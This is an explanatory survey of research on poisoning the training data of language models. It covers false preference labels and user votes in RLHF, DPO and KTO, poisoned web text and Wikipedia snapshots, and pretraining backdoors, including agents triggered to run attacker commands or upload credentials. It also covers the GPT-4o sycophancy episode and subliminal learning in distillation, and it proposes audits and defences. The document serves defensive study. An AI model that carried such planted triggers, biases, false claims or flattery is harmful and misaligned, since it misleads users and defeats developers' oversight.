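Suppose a travel assistant writes two answers, A and B, to a question x about night trains, and an annotator prefers A. Developers often use such choices to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score r. The usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). If A scores two points more than B, the predicted probability that an annotator prefers A is 88%. Training makes the recorded choices more probable, which raises A's score relative to B's. The developer then uses reinforcement learning to make the assistant write answers with high scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In a simpler variant called best-of-N, the assistant writes several answers to each prompt and the developer fine-tunes it on the highest-scoring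 one.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no separate reward model. It uses the assistant's own probabilities as the score:

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is the model before this stage, and β is a constant. A related method, KTO, needs only a vote for or against a single answer, which is the kind of feedback chatbot users give.

A false label changes the assistant directly when the training method is DPO or KTO. If the labels are used to train a reward model instead, the poisoning changes the assistant only if its effect also persists through the reinforcement learning stage, in which the attacker no longer labels anything.

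### Annotators, users and public datasets

| Contributor | Chooses the prompt | Writes the answers | Chooses the label | What the developer can know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid annotator | sometimes | no | yes | identity, employer, record of past work |
| Chatbot user | yes | no | yes | an account, possibly a new one |
| Contributor to a public dataset | yes | yes | yes | often only a user name |

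A chatbot provider has much less control over its users than a company has over paid annotators, whom it can test before hiring, show only chosen examples and monitor for months. Users decide what to ask and which answers to rate, and a banned user can open another account. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) warned that poisoning could become a bigger problem if developers automatically trained on feedback from millions of untrusted users.

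Developers don't always keep the information that would make paid annotators easier to check. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026), the preference datasets available to researchers don't reliably identify annotators, and usually omit their workload and what they had seen before. Most of the audits below need a provenance record that includes these details.

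### Early experiments with poisoned preferences

Rando and Tramèr simulated a hostile annotator by altering part of a public Anthropic dataset of about 42,500 pairs of answers, which people had compared for harmlessness. In each altered comparison, the prompt contained a trigger and the label favoured the more harmful answer. The table shows how often a 7-billion-parameter reward model preferred the safer answer.

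| Poisoned share | Ordinary test pairs | Same pairs with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% (212 comparisons) | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% |

A reward model that reversed every judgement when it saw the trigger would score about 26%, so the reversal was nearly complete with 5% of the data poisoned. The reversal didn't show up on the ordinary test pairs, which lacked the trigger. Searching the data for harmful requests wouldn't have helped either, since developers collect such requests to teach the model to refuse them.

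The chat model was harder to poison. Rando and Tramèr had to alter at least 5% of the comparisons before the trigger made it comply with harmful requests in general. With 3%, the attack worked if they ran reinforcement learning for two passes over the data instead of one. It also worked if all the poisoned comparisons concerned a single topic, but the backdoor then had little effect on other topics. They think poisoning 5% is probably impractical for an attacker. In this dataset, however, 5% is only about 2,100 comparisons, which one person could label in 35 hours at one a minute. In a dataset of a million, it would be 50,000, far more than one annotator could label unnoticed.

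*On the Exploitability of Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, also from 2023, tested a model poisoned to write longer answers to questions that began with "How". Its answers were longer than a clean model's for 70% of those questions and 54% of other prompts, so the trigger added only about 16 percentage points.

Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Venom*, added comparisons that favoured answers mentioning a particular company, group or product in a positive or negative tone. The attack used no trigger, so it planted a general bias rather than a backdoor. The added comparisons made up 1% of the first dataset and 4.6% of the second. On clean test pairs, the reward models' average accuracy changed by no more than 0.1 points. On the second dataset, however, the poisoned models scored the planted kind of answer above the original human-chosen one in 88% of cases, compared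 with 22% for a clean reward model. On the first, the rate rose from 65% to 90%. The clean model's 65% is surprisingly high, perhaps because another language model had written the planted answers and the reward model scored their style highly.

After three rounds of best-of-N training, the bias was present in 18 of 24 combinations of target, tone and dataset. Negative opinions were harder to instill than positive ones. In ten of the 12 positive cases, the chat model mentioned the target in at least 95% of its answers, even when the target was irrelevant. A person would notice this within minutes, but the reward model's accuracy score did not reveal it.

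Baumgärtner and colleagues also suggest that developers reduce the risk by getting the reward model's data and the fine-tuning examples from different sources. They had poisoned both, so they tried having a clean reward model choose among the poisoned chat model's answers. It rarely picked the planted answers until they made up the majority. The experiment only reranked existing answers, so it doesn't show how much of the bias would survive further training with the clean reward model.

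Later work studied training methods that have no separate reward model. Baumann applied Rando and Tramèr's attack to four of them, including DPO and KTO, in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors in Large Language Model Alignment* (2024). For the *POISONBENCH* benchmark (2025, first released in 2024), Fu, Sharma and colleagues used DPO to train 22 models on data in which 3% of the comparisons favoured mentioning a certain name whenever a trigger was present. They measured attack success as the percentage-point increase in mentions over a matched clean model. The average increase across four names ranged from 0.7 points for Yi-1.5-9B to 82 points for Qwen-1.5-14B.

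Larger models were not consistently safer. In the Qwen-2.5 family, average attack success was 8 points for the smallest model, 78 for the 14B model and 54 for the 32B model. Results for a single model also varied by name. Attack success on Llama-2-7B rose only 4 points for "Tesla" but 96 for "Trump". A tester who finds no sign of one suspected behaviour has therefore learned little about the others.

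Without the trigger, most models mentioned the name about as often as their clean counterparts did, usually within two points. Llama-2-13B differed by 16 points for "Starbucks". A tester could have found that backdoor by counting mentions in ordinary answers, but only if they had a clean model for comparison and knew which name to count.

### The smallest number of false labels

These experiments show that certain amounts of poison work, but not that smaller amounts would fail. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, May 2026) derives lower limits on the amount needed in a simplified case. "Offline" means that the developer collects all the comparisons before training starts. The attacker wants DPO to produce a particular target model, and can flip existing labels but cannot add comparisons. The model is log-linear, meaning that each answer's probability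 depends on a weighted sum of fixed features.

In this setting, flipping one label shifts the training gradient by

v = oβΔψ

where Δψ is the difference between the two answers' features and o is +1 or −1, depending on which answer the original label favoured. The shift is the same whatever the model's current weights are. Flipping a label removes a push towards one answer and adds a push towards the other. If the model already strongly favours the first answer, the push that disappears is weak and the new one is strong, so the total stays constant.

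Let g be the gradient of the clean data at the attacker's target model. Its length measures how strongly the honest labels pull away from that target. The attacker has to find flips whose shifts cancel g. No set of K or fewer flips can do this exactly if

‖g‖² > B²(K + μK(K − 1))

where B is the length of the largest shift and μ measures how closely the two most similar shifts line up, from 0 to 1. If g is ten times as long as B and μ is 0.2, the formula rules out every attack with up to 20 flips. If μ is 1, it rules out only attacks with up to nine. A dataset of varied comparisons is therefore easier to protect, because false labels don't all push in the same direction.

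A developer could use such a certificate to decide how many labels one annotator may safely supply, but it covers only the target model the developer specifies. Producing a different harmful model might take fewer flips. Real language models also aren't log-linear, and the effect of a flip on them generally changes during training.

Yang and colleagues tested their methods on small sets of real preferences from Reddit. In one test with 50 comparisons, they flipped seven labels and used the result as the target, and their search recovered exactly those seven. The retrained model was about 19 times closer to the target than to the clean model. The test confirms that the search works on a target built from known flips, but it doesn't establish how many flips an attacker would need for a harmful behaviour in a chatbot.

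### Auditing the annotators

A common check is to hide questions with known answers among the annotators' tasks. On 40 such questions, an honest annotator with a 5% error rate will make about two errors, while somebody who clicks at random will make about 20. This finds careless annotators quickly, but an attacker who mislabels only comparisons that contain a trigger will answer the hidden questions honestly and pass.

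Showing an annotator the same comparison twice, some weeks apart, has a similar weakness, because an attacker who always reverses the label when a certain phrase is present will give the same label both times. Showing the comparison once with a suspect phrase and once without would be more useful, as it applies the paired test to a person. The auditor needs a candidate phrase for this, and the annotator must not recognise the repeat.

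An auditor can also have a second annotator relabel some of the comparisons. Suppose honest annotators disagree 30% of the time, and the second annotator relabels a random 5% of the dataset that Rando and Tramèr used, with 212 poisoned comparisons in it. The sample would contain about 11 of the poisoned comparisons, and the second annotator would probably reject seven or eight of those labels. The poisoned labels would not stand out, because the second annotator would also disagree with more than 600 honest labels.

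Breaking disagreement down by annotator and topic makes the audit much more sensitive. If one annotator flipped 20 labels, all on prompts about lighthouses, a second person relabeling those comparisons would likely disagree with about 14 of them, compared with six if the annotator were honest. An honest annotator would reach 14 disagreements only about once in 4,000 audits of this size. An auditor who examines thousands of combinations of annotator and topic should still expect an occasional false alarm, and can send the flagged comparisons to a third person.

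In *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026) argue that audits should be partly random, because annotators may learn which items the auditor usually rechecks. They model the problem as a game in which the auditor commits to a policy and the attacker then responds to it. They recommend more auditing of comparisons that strongly influence the model and of annotators with unusual records. They report no experiment testing the proposal, and they acknowledge that it would be hard to estimate how much harm each false label does.

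Honest people often contradict themselves when rating, so inconsistency alone is not a sign of an attack. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found such contradictions in two public datasets. In one, an annotator rated an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. In the other, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. When two prompts had the same meaning but different wording, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. This inconsistency persisted among people who had passed attention checks, and personal characteristics predicted almost none of it.

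Removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6% of cases. The verdicts tended to shift toward "harmful" because the more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average. A developer who removed inconsistent annotators to keep out attackers would therefore mostly remove honest people and make the dataset stricter, while a careful attacker might stay in. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves the reward model.

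High agreement is not proof of honesty either. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that stressful working conditions could push many annotators' judgements in the same direction, so that averaging would not remove the bias. They propose a way to test this but have no results yet. The statistical point also applies to colluding annotators. If the errors of n annotators have correlation ρ, together they provide only as much information as

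n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For 100 annotators and a correlation of 0.1, that is about nine. An auditor should therefore compare annotators from different contractors as well as colleagues who work under the same conditions.

If the developer suspects one annotator, they can retrain without that person's labels, using the controls described for suspect data sources. It makes sense to start with the reward model because it takes less compute to retrain than the whole chat model, and in Rando and Tramèr's experiments a tenth as much poison was enough to affect it. If nobody stands out among 200 annotators, the developer can split them into two groups, train a reward model on each group's labels, and keep dividing the group whose model shows the behaviour. Eight rounds are enough to isolate one person, provided that person supplied all the poison. The test also requires a candidate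 trigger.

### Looking inside the reward model

An auditor can also examine what a reward model responds to. *SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations down into many features, each ideally corresponding to one recognisable theme. The researchers selected the features that differed most between chosen and rejected answers, then had GPT-4o judge which of these concerned safety. This left 32 of 16,384 features, including one that responded to harmful, explicit or discriminatory content.

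The researchers then scored each comparison by

score = Φ(chosen) / length − Φ(rejected) / length

where Φ is the total activation of the features linked to safe answers minus that of the features linked to unsafe ones. A low score means that the label favours the answer that looks less safe.

Shi and colleagues used this score to choose about 500 of roughly 102,000 labels (0.5%) to flip, and the smaller of their two reward models fell from 92.3 to 83.1 on a safety test. Flipping about 5,000 labels at random left it at 92.8. The number of wrong labels is therefore a poor measure of the harm they can do. The model's score for general chat hardly changed, going from 89.4 to 89.1. Unlike a hidden trigger, this kind of poison shows up in an ordinary safety test, but an average over many skills could hide it.

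Shi and colleagues also used the score to clean the data. Removing the lowest-scoring 4% of comparisons raised the two models' safety scores by 1.9 and 1.6 points, while removing a random 4% changed them by 0.7 and −0.5 points. They planted no false labels for this test, so they did not measure a detection rate for poison.

Swapping the chosen and rejected answers reverses the sign of the formula's score, so flipping a comparison with one of the highest scores would give it one of the lowest. An auditor could therefore look for flipped comparisons by reading the lowest-scoring ones and checking whether they share a phrase or an annotator. This assumes that the features still separate safe from unsafe answers, which is less certain if the reward model learned from poisoned data.

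### What a user can change by voting

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) studied an attacker with even less access than an annotator, who could send prompts to a chatbot and vote on its answers but could not write them. The researchers simulated the attacker's feedback and used KTO to train Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model, on 2,000 ratings, 10% of them poisoned. They then tested the model on questions that paired a true or safe option with a false or unsafe one.

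| Planted content | Bad option chosen before | Bad option chosen after | General knowledge score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A made-up animal is real | 5% | 51–65% | steady at about 60% |
| False financial news | 34% | 80.7% | up 2 points |
| Insecure code | not reported | 53% | similar, at about 70% |

The capability test missed the change because it had no questions on the planted subjects. The false claim had no trigger, so any user who asked about the animal could have encountered it.

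The size of the effect depends on the question format. With only two options, guessing would produce about 51%, so at the lower end the votes had made the model unsure whether the animal existed rather than convinced that it did. When Hillel and colleagues asked open questions, the false facts mostly disappeared, even with 40% of 5,000 ratings poisoned. With 5,000 poisoned ratings out of 10,000, the model gave the false answer 16% of the time. Insecure code was easier to plant, and appeared in 60% of the programs the model wrote after the standard 200 poisoned ratings. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening a habit the model already has is easier than teaching it a new fact.

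The training method mattered too. With DPO, the model chose the bad option in 11% of multiple-choice tests on the made-up animal and repeated the false claim in 5% of free answers. Hillel and colleagues call this comparable to KTO, which seems to overstate the similarity, but the results do suggest that the problem isn't limited to one method.

The number of poisoned votes mattered more than their share, as in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments. With 100 poisoned votes among 10,000 honest ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. Rando and Tramèr had concluded the opposite, because two passes over data with 3% poison had less effect than one pass with 5%. But a second pass only repeats the same comparisons. Hillel and colleagues tested the question more directly by adding honest ratings while keeping the number of poisoned ones fixed.

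Yang and colleagues cite a proof by Nika and others that again seems to suggest the opposite. It shows that an attacker who adds comparisons must add a number proportional to the size of the original dataset. The results may be compatible, because an attacker who wants to control a model's general behaviour has to outweigh all the honest data, whereas an attacker promoting a single false claim competes only with the few ratings that concern it.

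### Shifts without an attacker

User feedback can also make a model worse unintentionally. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it had become too flattering. The company later said it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, and that this, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. The usual evaluations and a trial with a small share of users had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

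Honest votes can have this effect because people like being told they are right. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe work by Sharma and others, who analyzed existing preference data and found that people tend to prefer answers that match their own views. A trial that measures users' approval will not reliably detect the problem, because flattery raises approval in the trial just as it does in the feedback used for training.

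Whoever organises the feedback can also influence the result, even if every judgement is honest. In *Feedback Gerrymandering* (November 2026), Liu, Guo and Conitzer give the example of two people, one likely to call health answers unsafe and the other likely to call political answers unsafe. If the organiser gives each of them the subject they are stricter about, the model learns from two unsafe verdicts. Swapping their tasks would produce fewer unsafe verdicts, although both people would still do the same amount of work and judge honestly.

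Liu and colleagues simulated this with existing judgements. They assigned people to items based on their past answers, while keeping each person's workload and the number of judges per item fixed. The largest effect by far was in a test on chatbot safety, where the share of new answers that the trained model classified as unsafe rose from 16% to 72%. In three other tests, the rise over a set of neutral assignments was 5 to 9 points, and one of these rises could have been due to chance. In a separate task about hazards in road videos, the researchers could move the model's average rating about 3.5 points up or down on a 100-point scale.

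None of the audits of individual annotators would detect this, because no annotator has done anything wrong. The developer has to log who assigned which items to whom. Liu and colleagues found that fixing some assignments by a rule that ignores past judgements reduced the organiser's influence in the video task. A developer who can assign every item at random can reduce it further, but can then no longer match items to people's expertise or availability.

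### Checks on user feedback

A simple precaution is to limit how many votes from one account can enter a training run. The experiments by Hillel and colleagues suggest that the limit should be a fixed number rather than a percentage. In a dataset of a million votes, a cap of 0.1% would let one account contribute 1,000, ten times as many as the attacker needed in the test with 10,000 honest votes. With a cap of five votes per account, the attack in that test would take 20 accounts. The developer can make this harder by excluding new accounts and counting votes on nearly identical answers only once. Caps do not prevent a model from learning to flatter when honest users all reward flattery.

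Delaying the use of feedback also helps. If the developer holds votes for a month before training on them, it has time to find groups of accounts that act together and delete their votes. Attackers also have to wait longer to learn whether an attempt has worked. During the delay, the developer can ask some users to rate the same answer again, because advice that felt pleasant at first may look worse later. The delay helps little, though, if nobody examines the votes in the meantime.

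The most informative check is to train two models from the same checkpoint, one with the new batch of feedback and one without, and ask both the same questions. The questions should go beyond general benchmarks, because those scores barely changed in these experiments. They should cover the subjects and claims that received the most votes in the batch, and some should invite flattery. Independent graders should judge the answers, because the users' own votes would favour whatever the model had learned from the batch.

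If the batch raised the share of false answers on one subject from 34% to 73%, as in the financial news experiment, a test with 200 questions would measure that 39-point difference to within about nine points. With 500 subjects and only 20 questions on each, about two unaffected subjects would show a difference that large by chance. As in a trigger sweep, the developer should retest the subjects with the largest differences, then remove the votes that caused any difference that persists and train again.

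## Measurements and experiments on poisoned web text

Anyone can publish a web page, whereas annotators and chatbot users need a contract or an account to influence a model. Most web text reaches a fine-tuned model through its base model's pretraining. Developers also make instruction data from web text, either by scraping question-and-answer sites or by having a model turn pages into exercises. A third route is a dataset of links, where the linked content can change after somebody has checked it.

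### Expired domains and encyclopedia snapshots

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) measured how much an attacker could have gained from such changes. They studied ten datasets of links to images, most with captions. In 2022, expired domains hosted between 0.29% and 6.5% of each dataset's images, with the highest shares in the oldest datasets. Control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, would have cost $60. New datasets had the same weakness. On the day COYO-700M came out, an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of it for under $1,000, because its makers had spent nearly a year collecting the links and some domains had expired in that time.

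To find out whether people still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought six expired domains from each, returned an error to every image request and counted the visitors. In six months they saw more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also searched two of the datasets for signs that somebody had already poisoned them this way, and found none.

Large text collections usually contain the text itself, so Carlini and colleagues' work on Wikipedia matters more for language models. Developers train on Wikipedia's official snapshots, which appear twice a month. Volunteers soon revert most vandalism, but a malicious edit that is live when the snapshot reaches the article stays in that copy permanently. The team could predict that moment to within about half an hour for most articles, and about a third of reversions took more than an hour. They estimated from the edit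 history alone that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles and between about 1% and 25% of articles in other languages. They concede that bans and limits on editing would have kept a real attacker well below these figures.

The team warned the maintainers of all ten datasets. Maintainers then added cryptographic hashes of the images to six of them: Conceptual Captions 3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The team also added a hash check to the most popular download program. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the problem with snapshots. Three similar datasets released after the warning, including Falcon RefinedWeb, still had no hashes.

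### Why 250 documents can be enough

In earlier pretraining experiments, researchers had assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the text, such as 0.1%. In a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Souly and colleagues tested that assumption by training 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and the larger ones received proportionally more text. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. The planted behaviour, writing gibberish after the trigger, was harmless. They detected it by the rise in perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is. A rise of 50 already meant visibly garbled output.

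The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded at every size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. Anthropic's published charts show a final rise of about 240 for the smallest model and between 400 and 520 for the others, so the number of documents needed varied less across model sizes than the strength of the effect did.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. The table compares that count with the size of the training text for the smallest and largest models, and shows how many such documents a hypothetical safety limit of 0.001% poison would allow.

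| Training text | Share made up by 250 poisoned documents | Poisoned documents within a 0.001% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% | 71 |
| 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% | 1,548 |

The limit would protect the small model, because even 100 poisoned documents were too few for the attack to work. For the large model, it would allow six times as many poisoned documents as the attacker needs. Even a tiny percentage limit therefore becomes less safe as the dataset grows, because it allows more poisoned documents while the attacker needs the same number.

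Random inspection also becomes less effective. If the average document has 1,000 tokens, an auditor who reads 10,000 random documents has about a 19% chance of seeing at least one of the 250 poisoned documents in the smaller collection and about a 1% chance in the larger one.

Souly and colleagues got a similar result when they resumed the training of Pythia-6.9B, an open model, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They then planted the same behaviour in GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The success rate passed 80% with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

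In the fine-tuning experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers fitted an equation to the attack success rate:

ASR = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

where n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples. To reach 80%, the equation requires about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and 34 in a dataset of 100,000. Souly and colleagues caution that other equations could fit equally well. Training settings had a much larger effect than dataset size. In one test on GPT-3.5-turbo, lowering the learning rate, which sets how far each example moves the weights, to a sixteenth raised the number needed from 20 to 90.

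These backdoors might not have survived in a finished chatbot. When the researchers trained the poisoned models to answer German questions in English, about 100 examples brought the attack success rate in GPT-3.5-turbo below 30%, and longer training brought it close to zero in Pythia. But that training directly opposed the planted behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted could not target it as well.

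### Tests of the result in 2026

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* describes a more realistic test of whether a backdoor survives later training on clean data. The experimenters trained three Qwen3 models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that operate a computer through typed commands. The hidden behaviour was to run a command of the attacker's choice. The table shows how often, after the clean training, the models did this in at least one of 32 attempts at the same prompt.

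| Model size | Trigger: an ordinary kind of file path | Trigger: a rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Counting the best of 32 attempts makes the backdoor look more reliable than it is. If all prompts were equally susceptible, a success rate of 8% per attempt would produce the 92.7%. An attacker might still be content with that rate, since an agent may encounter the trigger many times.

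The hidden behaviour rarely appeared straight after pretraining, because the models had not yet learned the format of a conversation. Clean fine-tuning taught them the format, and the backdoor then appeared. A developer who tested only the base model could easily have missed it. General test scores would not have revealed it either, since the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%.

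At 0.1%, the poison also came to 100 million tokens, about 240 times as many as in the 250 documents used in the 2025 study by Souly and colleagues. At 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, the largest model still showed the behaviour occasionally. A complicated action may therefore need much more poison than gibberish does to become reliable. The experiment can't separate the effect of the amount of poison from the effect of its percentage across model sizes, because every model trained on the same amount of text.

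For fine-tuning, Pallakonda and colleagues found a much higher threshold. They trained Qwen3-4B 161 times with different mixtures of clean examples and poisoned ones that taught it to upload credentials. They counted a backdoor as installed if it worked at least 90% of the time. No run reached that level with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up almost half the data, and success became common from about 1,000. Success showed no steady trend with the percentage of poisoned examples. This supports the idea that the count matters, but the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, compared with a hundredfold in Souly and colleagues' experiments. The results also show that 250 is not a general threshold.

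Percentages remain useful for other kinds of damage. In Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, the question is how much a model's predictions of clean text deteriorate. Compared with matched clean models, the relative increase in perplexity was roughly

Δ ≈ C · ε^a

where ε is the poisoned share, and C and a depend on the model and the length of training. There is no conflict with the constant count, because worse predictions across all text are a different outcome from a rare response to a trigger. The percentage also mattered for one kind of poison in data written by other models.

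### How much planted text reaches the training data

A published page affects training only if a crawler collects it and the developer's filters keep it. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance that text in public comment sections is collected and kept. They replaced comments in stored copies of pages and ran the copies through an open data pipeline, without posting anything on real sites.

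Of about 182,000 crawled pages, 3.4% had comments. The planted text survived extraction from the page in 71.9% of cases, and 5.5% of the remaining pages passed the filters for format, language and quality. The overall chance is

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to place 250 documents. The true number might be higher, because the researchers couldn't tell which sites would have blocked automated comments. An attacker couldn't have used advertisements, because their content didn't appear in the extracted text.

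Graf and colleagues then trained models with up to 1.3 billion parameters on data that included text favouring one of two rival companies, with no trigger. The largest clean model preferred that company in 52.5% of comparisons, compared with 63.7% when 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned and 71.5% when 0.1% were. After clean instruction tuning, the poisoned models scored only two or three points above the clean one. This difference could be chance, since the test had 20 questions for each of three pairs of companies.

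In these experiments, larger models kept less of the bias after clean training, whereas larger agents kept more of their backdoor. The most likely reason is that instruction-tuning data contains many ordinary questions and answers, which can correct a general bias, but nothing that resembles the backdoor's trigger. Neither team tested this explanation directly.

The same study examined the effect of having a model rewrite web pages before training. Rewriting removed gibberish and repeated instructions, but about two-thirds of the planted false claims kept their meaning, so rewriting is a poor safeguard against slanted text.

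### Sites said to publish for AI systems

In *Russia Is 'Grooming' Global AI Models to Cite Propaganda Sources*, Maxwell (2025) reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated Russian disinformation, according to research by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. Maxwell writes that propaganda publishers had shifted their target from human readers to AI models. The best-known example is a network called Pravda, which NewsGuard said was deliberately filling the web with Kremlin narratives for language models to use.

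Later studies measured chatbots' answers in more detail. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) summarises an analysis by the think tank Demos of 3,000 answers from five models. About one answer in six supported or amplified claims from an outlet under EU sanctions, and 52% explicitly rebutted them. In the Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each gave 128 answers and repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of them. The questions concerned topics with little mainstream coverage, so this rate does not apply to ordinary questions.

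These results are weak evidence that propaganda has changed what models learn in training, because many AI assistants search the web while they answer and can repeat a page published that morning. GDI itself attributes the problem to live search. The largest study, *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), collected 18,263 answers from four AI search assistants during Latvia's parliamentary election. Sources that hostile states own or influence appeared in 34.6% of answers in Russian, 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. The share didn't grow as the election approached, and the study attributes the differences mainly to how the assistants find sources.

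A better test of training's effect would use false claims that appeared only on the suspect sites. With search off, the tester would question one model whose training data ended before the claims appeared and another whose data ended afterwards. Suppose the older model accepts 4% of the claims and the newer one 5%, but the newer one accepts 35% with search on. Nearly all the effect would then come from live search, and the provider could reduce it immediately by excluding the sites from the search results. If the newer model instead accepted 35% with search off, the developer would have reason to suspect the training data. Comparing several models from each period would help, because a newer model may also differ in how readily it agrees with users.

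### Checks on scraped text

A hash check stops the expired-domain attack, but also rejects images with harmless changes, such as resizing. Carlini and colleagues compared a 2018 copy of Conceptual Captions 3M with a download from 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched exactly. Strict checking would have discarded the other 1.8 million. Keeping an archived copy avoids this loss where copyright and storage allow. The provenance record should include which copy the developer used.

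Snapshot dates matter because moderators need time to remove bad edits. Carlini and colleagues estimated that waiting a day instead of five minutes before finalising a Wikipedia snapshot would raise the share of vandalism that editors catch from 50% to 90%. Most sites have no comparable moderators. For these sites, Graf and colleagues suggest comparing copies of the same page from successive crawls and treating new user comments as riskier. Most new comments are harmless, so this method is more useful for choosing what to inspect than what to delete.

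Removing near-duplicates works when somebody publishes almost the same page many times. A common method splits each page into overlapping runs of, for example, five words and compares the runs. But if two unrelated 1,000-word pages contain the same 38-word comment, they share only 34 of 1,958 distinct runs, or 1.7%. A filter that removes pages sharing at least 80% of their runs would keep both. This may be why deduplicating whole pages made no difference in Graf and colleagues' experiment. Comparing individual comments or paragraphs would detect the repetition, but it would also flag quotations and standard legal notices and miss comments with different wording.

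Source-level sampling means choosing sites first and then reading several pages from each. If all 250 poisoned documents came from one site with 400 pages, ten random pages would almost certainly include a poisoned one. The auditor still has to pick the right site, so it makes sense to start with domains that recently changed owner or suddenly published far more than before. The method loses this advantage if the poison is spread across comments on hundreds of sites.

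Repeating a large model's pretraining without a suspect source would usually cost too much, but a smaller experiment is informative because the number of poisoned documents an attack needs is nearly constant across model sizes. The developer can train two small models on much less clean text, one with every document from the suspect source and one with none. The developer can also resume training from a checkpoint saved before the source entered the training data, once with the source and once without it.

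Both models need the usual fine-tuning before the comparison, because the agents' backdoor was barely visible without it. A difference between the models would be good evidence against the source. Finding no backdoor in a small model is weaker evidence that the source is safe, because the agents' backdoor worked on 92.7% of prompts in the 4-billion-parameter agent but only 13.1% in the smallest one.

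## Experiments on training data written by other models

A developer can avoid unknown annotators and websites by having another model, the teacher, write the training examples. The teacher then becomes an injection point itself, because the student, the model trained on its answers, can learn things that aren't visible in them.

In distillation, developers train a small student model on text written by a larger teacher model. They do this mainly to save money, since the student costs less to run. They also don't need the teacher's original training data. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, whose written reasoning became training data for smaller Qwen and Llama models.

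### Text, probabilities and live grading

| Form of teaching | What the student learns from | What a saved dataset shows |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled text | answers the teacher wrote | prompts and answers |
| Token probabilities | the teacher's probability for every possible next token | prompts and answers, but usually not the probabilities |
| Live grading | the teacher's probabilities for text the student is writing | prompts, and the student's own answers if somebody logs them |

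A teacher model's probabilities carry much more information than text sampled from it. If fine-tuning has raised the teacher's chance of writing "7" at a certain point from 10% to 11%, one example with probabilities shows the change exactly. An example of sampled text shows only which number the teacher wrote, so it takes about 3,600 examples for a one-point difference to reach twice the standard error.

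In live grading, or on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer and training reduces the average of

Σ log [p(y_t) / q(y_t)]

where y_t is the token at position t, p the student's probability for it and q the teacher's. If the student wrote "ferry" with a probability of 20% and the teacher would have given it 60%, that token contributes −1.1, and training makes the student more likely to write it.

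### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

In July 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported in *Subliminal Learning* that a student model can pick up a teacher model's traits from data unrelated to those traits. They instructed a model to love owls, had it continue lists of numbers, and kept only the answers that matched a strict numerical format. They then fine-tuned the original model on these lists, without the instruction, and it named the owl as its favourite animal much more often than before. The same happened with other animals, with trees, and when the data were code or written reasoning.

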